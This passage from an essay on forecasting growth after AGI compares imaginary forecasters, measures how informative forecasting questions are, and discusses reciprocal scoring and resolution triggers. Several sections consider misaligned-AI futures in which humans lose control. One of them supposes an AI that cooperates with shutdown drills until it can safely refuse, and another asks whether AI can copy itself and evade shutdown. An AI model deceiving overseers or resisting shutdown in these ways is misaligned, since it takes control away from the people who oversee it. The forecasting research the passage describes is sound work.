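4. How likely is it that people will still control major institutions ten years after AGI? What will growth be in years 1–5 if they do, and if they don't?
5. Ten years after AGI, how large will total output, energy use and human consumption per person be, compared with the year of AGI?
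6. If growth averages less than 5% in years 6–10, what will be the main cause?

For the last question, forecasters would divide 100% among several causes. The list could start with the reasons economists gave Karger and colleagues, such as slow adoption, and add deliberate restrictions, a disaster, and machine output that official statistics leave out.

The next two tables give the answers expected in seven futures. I have left out uncertainty within each future, so every row follows one simple path.

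Under delayed growth, the economy grows 3% a year for 12 years and then 20% a year. In the short burst, it grows 20% a year in years 3 and 4, and 3% a year before and after. Under sustained growth, it grows 30% a year from year 3. In the collapse, output falls 20% a year for five years.

| Future | Years to first 10% growth | Growth, years 1–5 | Years 6–10 | Years 11–20 | Years above 10% in the ten after a 15% year |
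|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed growth | 13 | 3% | 3% | 16% | 10 |
| Short burst | 3 | 9% | 3% | 3% | 1 |
| Sustained growth, people in control | 3 | 18% | 30% | 30% | 10 |
| Deliberate slowdown | Over 20 | 3% | 3% | 3% | – |
| Misaligned AI: collapse | Over 20 | −20% | 0% | 3% | – |
| Misaligned AI: uncounted machine output | Over 20 | 1% | 1% | 1% | – |
| Misaligned AI: boom without human control | 3 | 18% | 30% | 30% | 10 |

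The second table gives levels ten years after AGI, relative to a level of 1 in the year of AGI, and assumes an unchanged population. The energy figures are rough guesses.

| Future | People in control? | Output | Consumption per person | Energy use | Main cause of low growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed growth | Yes | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | Slow adoption or scarce equipment |
| Short burst | Yes | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 | Bottlenecks after the burst |
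| Sustained growth, people in control | Yes | 8.7 | 8.7 | 4 | – |
| Deliberate slowdown | Yes | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | Restrictions |
| Collapse | No | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Disaster |
| Uncounted machine output | No | 1.1 | 1.1 | 4 | Missing statistics |
| Boom without human control | No | 8.7 | 2.9 | 6 | – |

No single question separates all seven futures. The two booms have identical growth in every period, so only the questions about control, consumption and energy can distinguish them. The consumption question would not distinguish them if AI systems kept people rich while making all the important decisions. Delayed growth and a deliberate slowdown look almost the same for 12 years, except in their cause. The future with uncounted machine output is easier to recognise, because energy use quadruples while official output hardly grows.

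Consumption is also an imperfect measure of how well people live. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that its expert panel expected growth in advanced economies to double under rapid AI progress, but many panellists doubted that people would feel more satisfied.

### Two forecasters who both say 9%

Ana and Ben are imaginary forecasters who give the seven futures these probabilities:

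| Future | Growth, years 1–5 | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed growth | 3% | 30% | 25% |
| Short burst | 9% | 20% | 10% |
| Sustained growth, people in control | 18% | 35% | 5% |
| Deliberate slowdown | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| Collapse | −20% | 5% | 5% |
| Uncounted machine output | 1% | 0% | 5% |
| Boom without human control | 18% | 5% | 40% |

Ana and Ben would seem to agree on a platform with only growth questions. For the first five years, both have a mean forecast of about 9% and a median of 9%. Their full distributions are also similar. Each gives a 35% chance of 3% growth, and Ana gives a 40% chance of 18% growth where Ben gives 45%.

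| Question | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a year above 15% within ten years of AGI | 60% | 55% |
| If there is one, average number of the next ten years above 10% | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| Mean growth, years 6–10 | 14% | 15% |
| Chance that people are in control after ten years | 90% | 50% |
| Mean growth in years 1–5 if they are | 10.2% | 5.7% |
| Mean growth in years 1–5 if they are not | −1.0% | 12.5% |
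| Mean output after ten years | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Mean consumption per person after ten years | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| If growth is low in years 6–10, chance that restrictions are the main cause | 8% | 18% |

By the law of total probability, each forecaster's conditional answers must combine to give the original forecast:

mean growth = P(control) × growth with control + P(no control) × growth without control

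For Ana this is 0.9 × 10.2 + 0.1 × (−1.0), and for Ben it is 0.5 × 5.7 + 0.5 × 12.5. Both come to about 9.1%. If a forecaster's answers don't add up in this way, at least one answer is wrong. The check works for means and probabilities but not for medians. Ben's median is 3% with human control and 18% without it, which average 10.5%, not 9%.

The same law applies to growth and control. If growth exceeds 15% in at least one of the first ten years, Ana's estimate of the chance that people are in control rises slightly, from 90% to 92%, while Ben's falls from 50% to 27%. If there is no such year, Ana's estimate falls to 88% and Ben's rises to 78%. Ana would therefore welcome the first year of very fast growth, while Ben would treat it as a warning. A government that listened to Ana might hurry to build power stations, while one that listened to Ben might first want proof that it could still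 switch the systems off.

### Measuring how much a question would tell us

Forecasters can put a number on a question's usefulness, called its value of information. It is the amount by which they expect the answer to reduce their uncertainty about an "ultimate question" that matters more. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, measure uncertainty in bits:

H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p)

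This is 1 bit when p is 50%, and it falls to zero as p approaches 0% or 100%. If a smaller question has a probability q of a "yes", its value is

H(p) − q × H(p after a yes) − (1 − q) × H(p after a no)

Suppose the ultimate question is whether humans keep control, and the smaller question is whether there is a year of 15% growth. Ben should expect the answer to the smaller question to reduce his uncertainty about control by 1 − 0.55 × 0.85 − 0.45 × 0.76 = 0.19 bits, or 19%. For Ana, the expected reduction is only 0.7%. They now differ by 40 percentage points on control, and would differ by 64 points after a 15% year and 10 points without one. The expected gap is about 41 points, so they shouldn't expect the answer to bring them closer together.

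McCaslin and colleagues used this measure to test a way of finding good questions. In hour-long interviews, they asked 21 experts and three superforecasters for their probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Each person then named an event, usually by 2030, that was at least 10% likely and would greatly change their estimate. Assuming that event had happened, they named another for a later date, and repeated the process. The result is a conditional tree, in which each branch has its own estimate of the final risk. A tree for growth might branch first on when AGI arrives, then whether people restrict it, then whether they keep control.

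The researchers turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters rated a selection of them, and seven of them later rated popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Answering the best of them would reduce a superforecaster's uncertainty about extinction by 3.55%, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question.

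The comparison gave the interview questions an advantage, because the popular ones were not written to predict extinction. The averages also depend on very few people, and one person's strong opinion did much to raise the average for the best 2030 question. Still, McCaslin and colleagues give good reason to think that a question's popularity is a poor guide to whether it is worth asking. Experts and superforecasters also valued different questions. Whether aligned AGI would exist by 2070 was the most informative question for the experts, at 14.7% of their uncertainty, but only 0.4% for the superforecasters. A set of growth questions should therefore include some that each group finds informative.

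Even good short-term questions may resolve little of the disagreement about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of discussion between 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The answer to one of their best questions for 2030 would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. Questions about AI's near-term economic effects were not among the strong ones, so a few years of growth data would probably not settle the argument about risk.

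The worried group and the sceptics disagreed far more about AI's control over the future than about its abilities. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

AI systems could propose questions with less effort, though so far they haven't been very good at it. Dai and colleagues had eight models suggest a smaller question for each of 293 prediction markets, then measured how far the market price moved when the answer became known. The strongest model scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a baseline that picked the moment at random. All eight models are older than the leading ones of late 2026.

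Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* that models were also poor at predicting which facts their own forecasts would differ on. Comparing finished forecasts in pairs worked much better. Nine forecasts of a basketball game contained a median of 28 distinct points of disagreement, compared with four in two forecasts. If people are similar, researchers should collect written reasons from forecasters like Ana and Ben before choosing the conditional questions.

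### Reciprocal scoring

Some of the answers will not be known for decades. To reward forecasters before then, organisers could use reciprocal scoring, as the 2022 tournament on existential risk did. They would divide people with good forecasting records into two separate teams and reward each person more the closer their answer was to the other team's median.

Forecasters who are rewarded for matching one another could all earn the full reward by giving the same lazy answer. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which three people forecast how many people pandemics will kill over a century. They would all win if they all answered zero. But if they know that one of them always works hard, and expect careful work to lead to the same answer, the other two must also work hard to match that person's forecast.

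The researchers tested the method on 1,284 members of the public, who forecast oil prices, COVID-19 cases and similar quantities a few weeks ahead. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, one competed for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a control group had no reward for accuracy. On the main measure, the first two groups were equally accurate, and both beat the control group. On a second measure that used the whole forecast distribution, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy.

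This is weaker support for using the method on distant questions than it seems. The superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on real outcomes, which gave everyone a reliable target. Neither team would have such a target on the question of human control ten years after AGI.

In a second study, two teams estimated how many American lives 13 policies would save during the pandemic. Their rankings of the policies agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.83, but this agreement did not guarantee accuracy. Their combined median forecast for COVID-19 deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was almost 379,000.

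Reciprocal scoring could also hide the views that conditional questions are meant to reveal. If Ben expects the other team to think like Ana, he'll earn more by putting the chance of human control at 90% than by giving his real answer of 50%. In the study of pandemic policies, seven of the 19 people who answered a later survey admitted that they had sometimes reported answers that differed from their true beliefs, though usually not by much.

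In the 2022 tournament, people with higher reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of extinction risk. Hadshar warns that this may not mean they were better forecasters. Superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known. Reciprocal scores would be safer to use for encouraging effort than for deciding whose forecast to believe.

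### Conditional forecasts are not estimates of cause

Suppose forecasters expect faster growth if governments restrict AI than if they don't. This may be because governments are more likely to restrict AI when it is powerful, rather than because restrictions raise growth.

| | Chance | Chance of restrictions | Growth with restrictions | Growth without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI | 50% | 60% | 8% | 12% |
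| Weak AI | 50% | 10% | 2% | 3% |

Here restrictions lower growth whether AI is powerful or weak, by 2.5 percentage points on average. Yet mean growth is higher with restrictions (7.1%) than without them (5.8%), because most restrictions occur when AI is powerful. Karger and colleagues give the example of a mask mandate, which a government is more likely to impose when many people are dying. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* points out that the same problem affects conditional prediction markets.

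Researchers should estimate a policy's effect by asking what would happen if a government introduced it immediately and nothing else changed at first. In a 2026 survey by Karger and colleagues, economists judged each of six policies on its own. They thought job retraining would add 0.2 percentage points to growth under rapid AI progress, although they gave it only a 10% chance of happening.

Answers to causal questions can't replace the answers in Ana's and Ben's table, because the law of total probability requires growth in the futures where restrictions actually happen, not growth if someone imposed them at random. Causal questions are the right ones for choosing a policy, but comparing what forecasters believe requires ordinary conditional questions.

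### Conditions that never occur and triggers that people dispute

If AGI never arrives, nobody can score a forecast of what would follow it. Organisers can partly avoid this by asking for joint probabilities, which can always be scored. A forecaster might give a 60% chance of AGI by 2035 and a 15% chance of both AGI by 2035 and a year of 10% growth by 2040. Dividing the second by the first gives a 25% chance of such growth if AGI arrives by 2035. McCaslin and colleagues used a demanding version of this method, in which superforecasters gave probabilities for all 16 combinations of answers to four questions.

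Only one branch of a conditional question happens, so nobody can check both halves of Ben's forecast about control. Researchers can at best judge a method by its average performance over many questions, as Dai and colleagues did.

Disputes over when AGI arrived are harder to avoid. If one panel says 2028, another says 2033, and growth first reaches 10% in 2034, the delay is either six years or one. Using a GDP figure as the trigger would avoid the dispute, but it couldn't measure the delay because the trigger would be met only after growth had accelerated.

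The choice of trigger also affects forecasts of risk. In a survey after the 2022 tournament, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070, but 3% if world output exceeded its previous record by more than 15% by then. Part of the difference may be explained by the fact that people must survive at least until the growth figure is published to meet the second condition.

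Small differences between a conditional question and the original can be just as misleading. Superforecasters in that survey had put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 0.225%, and they put the chance of extinction if AGI arrived at 1%. The second question covered extinction from any cause, which the tournament's superforecasters had already put at 1%, so the apparent fourfold increase doesn't clearly show that they thought AGI would make extinction more likely.

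The best approach is to ask the same questions with two or three different triggers and publish the answers for each trigger separately. Forecasters should also give growth for fixed calendar years, so that readers can compare the forecasts even if people disagree about when AGI arrived.

### Questions nobody could settle after losing control

*AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) suggests a "resolution council" to judge questions that have no clear source. This works only while the council's members are independent, and they could hardly be independent if people had lost control of AI. Officials could hold regular drills in which they switch off important AI systems, and the council could use the results. A failed drill would be strong evidence that people had lost control, but a successful one would be weaker evidence that they had not, because a misaligned system might cooperate until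 it could safely refuse.

Questions about earlier and smaller losses of control are easier to settle. McCaslin and colleagues' most informative question for 2030 resolves as "yes" if AI systems in any one country do at least one of several things, including:

- cutting off at least 1% of the population from much of their money for a year
- keeping at least 5% of adult citizens from voting in a national election
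- restricting the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months

A "yes" would raise the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk about 13-fold and the experts' about twofold. But such an event would not have to involve misaligned AI. British banks froze almost 800,000 accounts in 2019–20 over possible financial crime, more than one for every hundred people. If banks let AI make such decisions and the freezes lasted a year, the question could resolve as "yes" through ordinary bureaucracy. A follow-up question should cover whether officials tried to reverse the decision and failed.

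A question can be useful even if nobody can ever settle it. Ana's 90% and Ben's 50% show a disagreement that doesn't appear in their growth forecasts.

### Reducing the work for forecasters

Forecasters who gave a range for each answer would have to supply about 30 numbers for the six questions. McCaslin and colleagues told superforecasters to spend about 20 minutes on each question. Experts were happy to be interviewed but much less willing to rate questions afterwards. In the eight-week discussion of AI risk, the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31. People willing to do that much work may not be typical of their professions.

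Organisers could give each expert a random selection of the questions, as McCaslin and colleagues did. They could also start from a completed example. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests taking someone else's breakdown of a problem and entering one's own probabilities, because correcting a flawed model is easier than building a new one. A sceptic could take Ben's table and change only the numbers that seemed wrong. This would save time, though Ben's figures might influence the sceptic's answers.

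AI could do some of the remaining work of writing and resolving questions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI research agents to write 1,499 forecasting questions and resolve them several months later. For a short survey, the most useful questions would be how likely human control is, how fast the economy would grow with and without it, and what the main cause would be if growth stays low. Ana and Ben differ much more on control than on any question about growth alone.

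### What could settle by 2030

| Indicator | What it could help to separate |
|---|---|
| Which AI scenario an expert panel chooses at the end of 2030 | Delay or restriction from AI that is still too weak |
| Share of adults working or looking for work in rich countries | AI that replaces workers from AI that mostly assists them |
| Whether revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | Fast adoption from slow adoption |
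| Energy use compared with official output | Uncounted machine output from real stagnation |
| Whether AI can copy itself and avoid being shut down | Futures with and without human control |

Several of these questions already have forecasts. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets anyone forecast extinction risk, four of the most informative earlier events, and the risk if each event does or doesn't happen. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers hiring, company valuations and the construction of large data centres, which would show whether AI companies were expanding before the rest of the economy responded.

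One of the strongest questions in the eight-week discussion was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Sceptics said a real demonstration would change their minds more than theoretical arguments, and the worried group would become less worried if years passed without one. A "yes" would show only that AI could escape control, not that it had done so.

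The tournament's question on whether Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists also has a 2030 deadline. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave "yes" a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. People who accept Bostrom's judgment could use the date of a "yes" as the starting point for questions about delay.

Telling a short burst from sustained growth will take longer. If growth first exceeds 15% in 2030, the third question won't have a full answer until 2040. But a return to 3% growth in 2032 and 2033, with no recession or new restrictions to explain it, would already make a burst much more likely.
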